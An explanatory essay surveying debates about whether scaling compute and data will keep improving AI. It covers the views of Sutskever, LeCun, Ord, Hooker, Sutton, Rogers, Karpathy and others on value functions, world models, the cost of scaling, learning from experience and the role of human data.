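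Sutskever's example of a better use of compute was a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without waiting for the game to end. Similarly, a model with a good value function could abandon a hopeless line of proof after a thousand steps and learn from the mistake immediately. Patel objected that the paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had suggested that such estimates are hard to learn because a solution can take so many paths. Sutskever expected deep learning to manage it. But he also said that anything a model can learn with a value function it can learn more slowly without one, and he thinks something else is missing.

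### What might be missing

Sutskever calls the years from roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. During the age of scaling, companies had a recipe that turned money into better models at low risk, so they all followed it. He thinks this period is ending because the supply of text is finite and because compute is already so large that another hundredfold increase would improve models without transforming them. In his view, the industry is returning to research, now with big computers. When commentators took the interview as a prediction that progress would stall, he clarified that he expects current methods to keep bringing improvements, but that something important will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

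Sutskever thinks today's models lack the ability to generalise as people do. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks the models are an extreme version of the first. That would explain why they do so well on tests yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

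Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people an advantage in vision and movement. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, an example he credits to LeCun, but he considers this weak evidence because a five-year-old can already recognise cars. Mathematics and programming are better evidence because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn those quickly, they probably have a better learning algorithm.

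Patel exposed a weakness in this argument when he asked what the gifted student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that the student simply has "it". Another possible answer is years of school, conversation and reading, which look more like pretraining. Sutskever said he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them for commercial reasons, so nobody outside his company can assess them.

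Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is more specific about the gaps. He told Big Technology that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, which he expects in continual learning (learning after training ends), memory that stores only what matters, and long-term reasoning and planning. He also sees plenty of room to improve known techniques. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's. He lists missing abilities without specifying methods, so a believer in scale could accept his list and argue that longer context and more reinforcement learning will supply all of them.

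LeCun goes further than either. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes him as saying "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He left Meta in 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to build an alternative.

LeCun objects to predicting raw data. Gwern's case for pretraining depends on the last bits of prediction error being the ones that take the deepest understanding to remove. That is plausible for text, where someone chose every word. In a video, much of the remaining error lies in details like the exact flicker of leaves and water, which no model could predict and from which it would learn little. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) therefore predicts summaries instead. One network turns the visible part of a scene into a compact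 summary, another does the same for the hidden part, and a third learns to predict the second summary from the first. Designers have to prevent the system from giving every scene the same summary, because its predictions would then be perfect but the summaries would contain no information about the scenes.

The resulting world model would represent how the world changes and how actions change it. A system that acts could use it to simulate moves before making them and to break a large goal into smaller ones. The early evidence is modest. Transformer describes a robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the design, that moved particular objects on command without having seen them before, but notes that such planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Language models already do a far wider range of work. LeCun objects to scaling text predictors, much as Sutton does, though Sutton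 puts more emphasis on learning from experience. LeCun is not defending hand-written knowledge, and a JEPA can also scale with data and compute.

### How long a new paradigm would take

Sceptics often argue that AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion. He asks how far back in the history of AI the sceptics want to go. LeCun would keep deep learning but replace the language model, so the advance he needs is about as big as the transformer, which was nine years old at the time.

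Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate when the next such advance will come. The law is a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, if the current paradigm is a years old, the chance that it survives at least t more years is a/(a + t). By this rule, the transformer has an even chance of being replaced within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has an even chance of being replaced within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. He thinks the wait will probably be shorter, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems are starting to help them. The new method would also catch up quickly, because the computers needed to scale it already exist.

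This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that needing a new paradigm puts AGI beyond their lifetime, but it is a weaker guide to dates. The same formula gives a 25% chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years, and that deep learning's takes more than 48. It also estimates when the next advance of a certain size will come, which may not be the advance that AGI needs, and Hassabis allows that AGI may need two. Still, Hassabis is an example of what Alexander describes, because he thinks that breakthroughs are missing and still gives even odds of AGI this decade.

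Alexander's second argument is that forecasters can simply extrapolate from language models. While scaling works, he says, laboratories have no reason to gamble on anything else, and if it stops, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals until one works. That timeline is doubtful, because if better algorithms often look worse at small scale, as Chung believes, a quick trial may reject the right one. Sutskever thinks a convincing trial need not be enormous. He pointed out that AlexNet, the image network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, equal to perhaps two of today's. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after researchers had tested it with increasing amounts of compute, and Sutskever agreed. The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues are consistent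 with both points. Even among their tiny networks, a modern transformer had a lead of about eightfold over the LSTM, which was large enough to notice, but a single small run would not have shown that the lead might grow into the hundreds.

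## The view that scaling has hidden limits

Some researchers accept that scaling has worked but dispute what people infer from the curves. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the usual inference, that scaling laws offer "a predictive framework for estimating the return on investment" in larger models and more data. Sceptics answer that a curve can forecast loss accurately and still leave the return unknown, because the return also depends on how long anyone can pay for the next step and on what a lower loss is good for.

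### The price of each step

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the argument about price in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. Kaplan's graphs look like steady progress because both axes are logarithmic, with compute spanning many orders of magnitude and loss only about half of one. Ord turns the formula round. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), then accuracy, which he defines as one divided by the loss, rises as C^(0.05), and the compute needed to reach accuracy a is

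C = k × a²⁰.

Doubling accuracy, or halving the loss, takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute, 2¹¹ times the data and 2¹³ times the parameters. Problems that computer scientists consider tractable rarely have exponents above 3. Ord also estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the previous model. On Kaplan's curve, an increase of that size removes a little under a fifth of the loss. Ord says that in most fields, needing 70 times the resources for a visible improvement would be proof that things were going badly.

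Ord thinks better algorithms don't change this, because they lower k but leave the exponent at 20. That fits what Gundlach and colleagues found for the refinements made since 2017. It doesn't fit the transformer itself, whose loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's. So the exponent has improved at least once, and Ord allows that it could improve again, since people learn without reading the whole internet.

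Halving the total loss is also a slightly unfair measure, because part of the loss comes from text that nobody could predict. Ord notes that DeepMind's later curve isn't quite straight on logarithmic axes and interprets this as even worse scaling. But the unpredictable part would bend the curve this way even if the rest of the loss kept falling at a steady rate.

Ord concedes that value may grow much faster than accuracy. In his account, the curves impressed Sutskever and Amodei because companies could still afford to spend thousands of times more, and the result might be a system able to do over half of human work. His paradox is that progress per year has been impressive while progress per dollar has probably been getting worse. A note on Gwern's website, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, proposes reserving the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known power laws predict.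 Ord calculates how expensive progress is under those power laws, so his findings don't show diminishing returns by that definition.

### Cheaper compute and bigger budgets

Sutton's argument rests on computation getting cheaper, but much of the recent growth in compute came from companies spending more. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the raw compute of a frontier training system grows about 160-fold in four years. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast the inflation-adjusted price of computing falls. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the growth in spending.

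| Source of growth | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper compute | 1.39× | 7.0 years |
| Higher spending | 2.55× | 2.5 years |
| Both together | 3.55× | 1.8 years |

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth, and spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. The post puts the cost of a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly the frontier in 2024, at $4–5 billion. If that cost grew 2.55 times a year for five years, one system would cost $430–540 billion.

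If budgets stopped growing, compute would still get cheaper, but a 70-fold increase would take about thirteen years instead of a little over three. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) estimates that without continuing gains in efficiency, advanced performance could require millennia of training or unrealistically large numbers of chips. Forecasts that extend the growth of the past few years would fail if spending leveled off, but the bitter lesson would still hold, since Sutton gave no dates.

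Ord describes how spending might keep rising anyway. Each model could earn enough to pay for the next until electricity, chip factories or data ran short, and before then the models might become good enough to improve their own algorithms. This makes the date of the plateau hard to predict, but growth from spending still depends on investors, who can change their minds, whereas hardware gets cheaper whether or not the last model made money.

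### Lower loss and real ability

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist wrote *larger language models may disappoint you* in July 2021 and posted it that November as an unfinished draft, some of which he no longer endorsed. He accepts that loss will keep falling, perhaps to its lowest possible value, and doubts only that models will get smarter fast enough along the way to matter.

Gwern's evidence for the scaling hypothesis was the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but nostalgebraist thinks the tests behind it were bad. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 mostly by prompting, which means describing a task or showing examples and letting the model continue the text. Training rewarded the model for guessing what a writer would put next, mistakes included, so a wrong answer may be a good guess. A larger model may also score higher because it is better at guessing which task is intended. Another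 writer, janus, tested French-to-English translation and found that in its worst failures without examples, GPT-3 often did not attempt a translation at all. Once the prompt was clear, extra examples did not help.

Nostalgebraist preferred what he called ecological evaluation, in which the tester trains the model on the task, so that the model is rewarded for using its abilities. On most of the GPT-3 paper's tests, GPT-3 with only a prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, an older transformer 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on the task. Either prompting failed to show most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little. He wrote that nobody knew which. In November he added that a paper from March had already found a suitable method for evaluating GPT models this way, though he knew of no such results at GPT-3's size.

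He expected scale to "de-noise" abilities that small models already had. He thought larger models would be useful but banal, would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and would achieve little in abstract reasoning. The forecast about reasoning had failed by June 2026, when Altman could cite an OpenAI model's disproof of a mathematical conjecture. Laboratories now add reinforcement learning to pretraining, however, so the forecaster could still argue that the result doesn't show what a larger text predictor would have done alone.

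Evidence against his claim that abilities almost never appear suddenly came sooner. In November he noted preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance improved smoothly on two tasks and jumped on two others at around 100 billion parameters. He also predicted that GPT-4 would still write stories in which a dead character turns up alive, only a little less often. That forecast is nearly impossible to disprove, because one such story is enough to confirm it.

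In a reply under the essay, janus explained how smooth improvement could produce a jump. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any fatal mistake ruins it.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

This is a serious problem for the essay because it means removing noise can be enough to create an ability. Nostalgebraist said he hadn't considered the argument, but answered that writing ordinary text also takes many steps and yet improves gradually, probably because most of those steps are easy even for small models.

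### Uneven reliability

A model can improve on average and still fail where nobody expects it to. The economist Joshua Gans studies this pattern, which he calls artificial jagged intelligence. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places all tasks along a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points, on average λ of them per unit of length, and fills the gaps by interpolation. The true answer wanders at random between the points, so in a gap that runs from a to b the expected squared error at x is

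(x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

Averaged over the gap, the error is one sixth of the gap's length. The mean gap is 1/λ long, but a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, because long gaps cover more of the line. The gap around a randomly chosen task therefore averages 2/λ, and the expected error is 1/(3λ), twice the value calculated from the mean gap.

Gans compares this to a bridge that alternates 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. Gans treats scaling as an increase in λ and concludes that it lowers the error but leaves the relative unevenness unchanged.

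This limit is much weaker than it sounds, because people usually care about a fixed standard. A walker who refuses any span over 6 metres can't use the first bridge but can cross all of the second. The same holds in the random version, where the share of tasks in gaps longer than g is (1 + λg) × e^(−λg). If g is fixed at the initial average gap around a task, 41% of tasks lie in longer gaps. Doubling λ cuts that to 9%, and doubling it again cuts it to 0.3%, so bad failures become rare faster than the average error falls.

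The pessimistic conclusion could still hold for two reasons. Gans gives no figure for the compute needed to double λ, and if his error behaved like Kaplan's loss, doubling λ would multiply the compute by Ord's factor of a million. His basic model also assumes that scaling adds knowledge evenly along the whole line, though he notes that real coverage varies, which could leave some regions hard even at large scale.

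Users also can't see where the gaps are. In Gans's model, someone who must trust every answer or none will rationally reject an AI that is good at many tasks, while someone who can tell which answers are unreliable gains from even a poor one. A company might therefore help the first kind of user more by making the AI signal its uncertainty than by making it larger. An essay on Econlib compares Gans with Sutton and notes that Gans neither cites nor refutes the bitter lesson. Sutton's claim is about which methods perform best, and those methods can still be unreliable.

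### Whether the hypothesis can fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask what evidence could count against scaling. They consider the claim that loss falls as a power law of compute testable, since loss could stop falling, but uninteresting on its own, since loss matters only if it is connected to ability. The important claim is that new abilities emerge as loss falls. They argue that this claim can't be tested as stated because it doesn't specify which ability will appear or at what scale. If an ability fails to appear, a supporter can always say that the next model will have it.

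The way researchers score a test can also create an apparent jump. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who found that the GPT models' arithmetic improved suddenly when only a fully correct answer counted, and gradually when nearly correct answers earned partial credit. Janus's 100-step task also counts only a fully correct result. The jump on that task matters in practice, since a user may need the whole answer, but it can be predicted from the accuracy of each step.

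Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to register exact predictions before they train a model. Naming an ability and a date would answer part of their objection. Amodei's ten-year forecast of a "country of geniuses" has a date, although people could argue about whether a system deserved the name. A better forecast would give a test, a pass mark and an amount of compute, because a missed date may only mean that companies spent less than expected. It would also need an upper limit, an amount of compute beyond which the forecaster would give up the scaling hypothesis, because otherwise a missed target would refute only the forecast.

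Even then, part of the objection stands. Human scores on different reasoning tests rise and fall together, which is why psychologists think the tests measure something real. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report that language models' IQ results lack this pattern, so a model could pass the named test without having the named ability. Oddly, they also include unpredictability in their definition of emergence, so anyone who predicts an ability exactly no longer holds the hypothesis they criticise. Gwern's strong hypothesis requires more sophisticated behaviour to arrive with scale, whether or not anyone predicts it. His 2022 essay speculated about 2023 and 2024, and a third party evaluated those guesses in October 2024.

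### Hooker's case that returns are weakening

Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the returns to scaling are already shrinking. She points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with under 5% of its parameters. According to the blog post *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models. She credits techniques that need little extra training compute, such as training models to follow instructions, and adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss.

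Hooker told Fortune that most laboratories wouldn't quadruple the size of their models each year, "mainly because we're seeing saturation in the architecture". Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, reports that her new company, Adaption Labs, is building systems that need less computing power, so she has a financial interest in the argument. But Hooker (2024) had already questioned, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, whether bigger is always better.

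She compares models by size, which is only one part of scale. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so an 8-billion-parameter model would use as much compute as a 176-billion one if it trained on 22 times as much text. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that laboratories now train small models for longer because they are cheaper to run, and that training compute rose between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B while the size stayed the same. Laboratories also distil small models from large ones, for example by training them on text that the large one wrote. Counting only the compute used to train the small model then leaves out much of the compute needed to produce it.

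The other reply to Hooker is that capability measures kept rising through September 2026. This is strong evidence against reading her title to mean that progress was about to stop. It is weaker evidence about returns, because spending also rose and, by Ord's arithmetic, progress can be rapid even as gains become more expensive. The later gains also fit part of her case, because she expected progress to come from compute that models use while answering, and reasoning models use a great deal of it. Testing whether returns have weakened would require plotting capability against all the compute behind each model, including reinforcement learning and the large models used for distillation.

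## The view that AI must learn from experience, not human text

Language models learn in the way the bitter lesson recommends. A general learning method finds the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry in the data, without designers writing them in, and it finds more as compute grows. But the data fits the lesson badly because people wrote it, so Sutton thinks language models will eventually lose to agents that learn from the consequences of their own actions. Nobody has yet built such an agent on a large scale, so the evidence in the dispute comes partly from history and partly from experiments with language models.

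### Sutton's objections

In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in "lots of human knowledge". Adding more text improves the models, which feels like progress, but the supply of text is finite. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would make them another example of the bitter lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

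Sutton also thinks language models lack a goal. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton answered that this isn't a goal, because predicting a token doesn't change which tokens arrive. He argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a model has no ground truth for checking what it learned from people. Patel regarded pretraining as a good prior, a starting belief that later experience can correct. Sutton replied that a prior has to be about something that can turn out true or false.

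This objection applies well to a model that has only been pretrained, but less well to the models of 2025, which laboratories also trained by reinforcement learning to produce right answers and working code. When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton granted that they do, in a way, have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of a mathematical step, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions lead to. On that view, the objection still applies to much of science and ordinary work, including many tasks that Amodei admits are hard to check.

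Patel then asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people become attached to it. "Always" is too strong. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned first from human games and still played better than any human, although a successor that used no human games was better still. Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, praise another counterexample, AlphaProof, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the Olympiad, generated a hundred million proofs by reinforcement learning, but it started with about 100,000 by human mathematicians.

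Sutton has since softened his position. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, he said that prior knowledge "can help" and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed, his former student and now his business partner, said that laboratories could do as much pretraining as they liked, but he objects that the models stop learning afterwards. This complaint is narrower and much easier to defend. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel restates it in terms of the bitter lesson. He argues that most of the compute used on a language model goes into running it for users, and the model learns nothing while it runs.

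### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, programs became superhuman at games by playing them, but never got beyond closed problems with exact scores. In the era of human data, language models learned to do a very wide range of things by imitating people, but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton want an era of experience, in which AI has both that range and the ability to make its own discoveries.

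In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people limits what an AI can learn. An agent that learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one that learned from the people of 300 years ago might explain them by Newton's laws. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by running experiments. Silver and Sutton see the same problem with rewards. If a human expert grades an idea before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn to find ideas whose value the expert doesn't recognise.

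Silver and Sutton's agents would learn over one long stream of activity, not in separate conversations, and would act through computers and instruments. They would plan with a model of how the world responds and earn grounded rewards, which depend on measured consequences. If a user asked for help getting fit, for example, a small network could turn heart rate, sleep and steps into a score, and the user's later complaints or satisfaction could adjust that network. People would still be involved. Silver and Sutton note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and much of that experience involves people.

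An agent like this needs some way to learn from a goal that lies far in the future. Sutton's answer is temporal-difference learning, which he helped to invent. The agent keeps a value function V, the running estimate that Sutskever also described. After each step it computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s is the situation before the step, s′ the situation after it, r any reward received on the way, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. A chess player who puts her chances at 50%, takes a rook and now puts them at 80% has a δ of 0.3 (with γ at 1 and no reward until the end of the game). Sutton thinks the same process could guide someone through ten years of building a company. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doesn't find this compelling and suspects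 that something other than reinforcement learning is going on.

Faster chips can speed up learning from games, but they don't make the real world run faster. AlphaProof could generate a hundred million proofs because a computer checked them. A health agent gets one night of sleep data per user per day, so collecting a hundred million nights would take a million users more than three months, however much compute the company owned. Silver and Sutton say this delay could make AI safer by slowing its self-improvement. More compute would still help the agent replay its memories or plan for longer inside its learned model, but part of its progress would depend on how quickly it could collect new experience.

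### OaK and the state of the work in 2026

Sutton's design for the agent is OaK, short for options and knowledge. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach the door. Knowledge is what the agent believes each option will lead to. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk that Sutton gave at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, every part of the system learns continually, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions in a five-step cycle:

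1. It constructs a feature, something it can notice about its situation.
2. It sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that solves the problem.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads.
5. It plans using the model.

Sutton illustrated this with a video of a baby going from toy to toy. He described the baby as trying to make a sound happen again, a problem nobody had given it.

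Sutton and Javed justify this design with what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, at least because it contains other agents that are just as complex. An agent therefore cannot learn everything in advance, and its approximations should suit the part of the world it encounters. For example, a new employee is useful after a year because she has learned about her company and its clients, which school could not have taught her. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason, since the program that generates it is a small world compared with the real one. His interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed out that some self-driving companies do well by training mostly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they differed from real roads, and that an agent should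 make and correct its own.

Language models adapt within a conversation, and some products save notes about a user, so they are not quite frozen. Huang also mentioned the coding tool Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model from users' behaviour. Javed agreed that this was continual learning but called it inefficient, because it pools data from thousands of people and can't teach something specific to one person's copy. Updating a network on one example at a time tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what the network learned before. Networks that train for a long time can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things.

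Sutton proposes two remedies. One gives every connection its own learning speed, which the network also learns, so that most connections barely change with each new example. The other, continual backprop, modifies the standard training algorithm to keep adding new, randomly set units, because ordinary training starts with random variety and gradually loses it. Javed doesn't think either method would work if applied to an existing language model, since the network has to learn how to learn from the start of training. If he is right, Patel's plan of adding experience to today's models fails for a technical reason unrelated to human bias.

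Sutton told Sequoia that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", but he was more cautious in a lecture at MIT on 13 May 2026. He said that the field had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and still didn't have it. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him as saying "that's the principal reason why I can't show you large scale examples". He also said that language models are both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample to it, and that we will have to see whether something supersedes them.

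In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab aims to build an agent that could one day run on 20 watts, and the founders want it to have a trillion parameters. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but hopes it will be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton has also become less optimistic about existing methods. In 2025, he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. Silver also left Google DeepMind, in January 2026, to start a company called Ineffable Intelligence,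 and Fortune lists other new laboratories working on continual learning.

### Two ways for human knowledge to get in

Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing, separates two readings of Sutton's essay in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post for the blog track of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. The "soft" reading is Sutton's own claim about the history of AI, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. She doubts that many researchers in her field seriously hold the hard reading, and she asks whether language models are evidence for even the soft one.

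Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system. It doesn't count the knowledge in the training data, an omission Rogers calls a loophole. A chess or Go program can generate as much data as it needs, choose which positions to study and treat every result as equally reliable. Language models need text that somebody has written, so developers must use what exists, and its quality depends on why the writer wrote it. Rogers concludes that scaling has increased the field's dependence on human knowledge. Using text written by a model doesn't remove this dependence, because that model also learned from people.

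The loophole grows when developers choose data to raise particular scores. Rogers compares this with early symbolic AI, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of a pattern instead of writing it by hand. The method works well for common cases but badly for rare ones. Suppose a language had a million patterns, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank. The most common thousand would cover 52% of all occurrences, and the most common hundred thousand would cover 84%, so a model that knew only those hundred thousand would still meet an unknown pattern about one time in six.

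| Where the knowledge comes from | Example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Designers write it in | A formula for judging chess positions | The designers' understanding and time |
| A learner finds it in people's data | Pretraining on internet text | How much people have written, and how well |
| A learner finds it in tasks that people set | Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | How many tasks people can make and check |
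| A learner finds it in its own experience | Self-play in Go | Compute in a simulator, time in the real world |

Language models easily pass the bitter lesson's original test, which is about how a system is built. They replaced systems full of hand-written linguistic rules, and Sutton himself counts this as a victory for general methods. But he also wrote in 2019 that "We want AI agents that can discover like we can", not agents that contain what people have discovered. Pretrained models contain a great deal of what people have discovered, so they follow his advice about how to build a system but fall short of the purpose he gave for it.

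Rogers doesn't accept his conclusion that AI should learn from experience, however. A company that trained its customer-service chatbot by trial and error on live customers would subject them to the chatbot's mistakes. She also thinks that in some subjects, human knowledge is part of what there is to learn. An agent could discover gravity on its own, but it could never work out from physics what a word means to the people who use it. For such subjects, she expects better models to need better human contributions, so she wants developers to credit and reward the people who write the data. Her argument seems right for language and culture but much weaker for protein folding or engine design, where the answers can be found by experiment.

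### Whether imitation and experience are different in kind

Patel thinks that Sutton's categories are less separate than they look. Imitation, he argues, is reinforcement learning with an episode one token long: the model guesses a token, and its reward depends on how well it predicted the real one. The mathematics partly bears him out. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the token a person actually wrote. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to raise ln p. If the model instead guessed a token at random from its own probabilities and earned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, its average reward would be p. The two gradients, the directions in which training pushes the parameters, are related by

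∇p = p × ∇ln p.

For any one token, then, pretraining and reinforcement learning push the model in the same direction, but with different strengths. When the model gives the right token a probability of one in 100,000, the reinforcement signal is on average 100,000 times weaker, because the model is rewarded only when it guesses that token, while pretraining always supplies it. The equation also doesn't answer Sutton's main objection, since the reward still comes from agreeing with a human writer. Patel accepts this, and says the useful question is whether imitating people helps a model learn from ground truth later.

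DeepSeek's R1-Zero, published alongside R1 in January 2025, is good evidence that a language model can learn from experience. DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics and programming, with no worked solutions to imitate, and used a set of rules to check its final answers and their format. The model's score on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from about 16% to over 70%. It also learned to write longer chains of reasoning and recheck its own steps. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as a sign that the era of experience may have begun.

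Later systems removed the human-written problems as well. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model invent programming puzzles and then solve them, while a Python interpreter checked the results. The model earned rewards for inventing puzzles that it could solve only some of the time. The process started from a single trivial program, yet the model's scores on standard mathematics and coding tests improved.

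These results support Sutton on the later stage of training, where examples of human reasoning proved unnecessary and a simple reward did much of what developers had been doing by hand. They support Patel on the beginning, because each system started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including many worked solutions. DeepSeek also brought back some examples to train R1, largely because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

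An untrained network might never earn a reward to learn from. If it chooses at random among 100,000 tokens, and only one particular ten-token answer earns a reward, it will need 10⁵⁰ attempts on average to get the first one. A Go program gets useful feedback from the start, because even a game between two random players ends with a winner. This is one reason why success at learning Go from scratch doesn't transfer easily to open-ended problems. Sutton's answer is that his agent would learn from everything it observes as well as from its reward. It would predict what happens next and correct itself, as a language model does with text, but it would be predicting the effects of its own actions.

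### The cost of starting over

In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Andrew Trask, founder of the privacy-technology non-profit OpenMined, argues that throwing away what nature and humanity have learned would mean repeating evolution's work. He says this might take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, while current models use about 10²⁶. He gives no derivation, and the figure looks too high. He counts the neural activity of 10³⁰ living organisms, but nearly all of them are microbes, which have no neurons. Ajeya Cotra's widely used 2020 estimate, which also counts the neural computation of all animals since nervous systems evolved, is about 10⁴¹ operations.

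Trask's conclusion still holds after the correction. A training run of 10⁴¹ operations would be 10¹⁵ times larger than today's. If compute kept getting cheaper at 1.39 times a year and budgets stayed the same, such a run would take about 105 years to become affordable. The better objection is that nobody proposes to repeat evolution, which searched blindly and required animals to stay alive and fed along the way. Sutton wants to write down a learning procedure directly, and he notes that a digital agent has to go through childhood only once, since developers can copy it.

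Trask also argues that human data are far from exhausted, because laboratories train on perhaps 100–200 terabytes while the world has digitised about 180 zettabytes. He converts that to 180 trillion terabytes, which is a thousand times too many, but his ratio of about a billion to one is correct. However, the ratio compares bytes, which are a poor measure of knowledge. The 180-zettabyte figure matches a common forecast of all the data that people and machines would create or copy in 2025, including duplicates and streamed video. The hospital and company records that he hopes to open up could be very valuable, but nobody has shown that they contain a billion times as much knowledge as the data laboratories already use.

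Karpathy's reply starts from a similar point but is more sympathetic to Sutton. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he agrees that language models don't fully follow the bitter lesson, since people write the pretraining text, curate the later examples and tune the mixture of reinforcement-learning tasks. But he doubts that a pure alternative is available, because he thinks Go is too simple and closed to prove much and animals don't start from nothing. Evolution prepares a newborn zebra to run within minutes, so it doesn't have to start by twitching its muscles at random. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can use the internet for pretraining, and Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution".

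Pretraining is a rather poor copy of what evolution did. The human genome has about three billion letters, which take at most 750 megabytes to store, while the brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. The genome can't specify each connection, so it must hold something far more compact, such as a wiring plan, some reflexes and a way of learning. A pretrained model instead starts with particular facts learned from trillions of words of text. The genome's small size supports Sutton's view that the core of an intelligent agent might fit in about five pages of code, but it doesn't show what that code would be.

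Karpathy calls language models ghosts, meaning statistical distillations of human documents, and contrasts them with animals, which learn from experience. He thinks further training might make the models more like animals, or they might stay permanently different and still change the world, as planes did without becoming birds. He regards the bitter lesson as an ideal to pursue but perhaps never reach, and says he holds his view with "double digit percent uncertainty".

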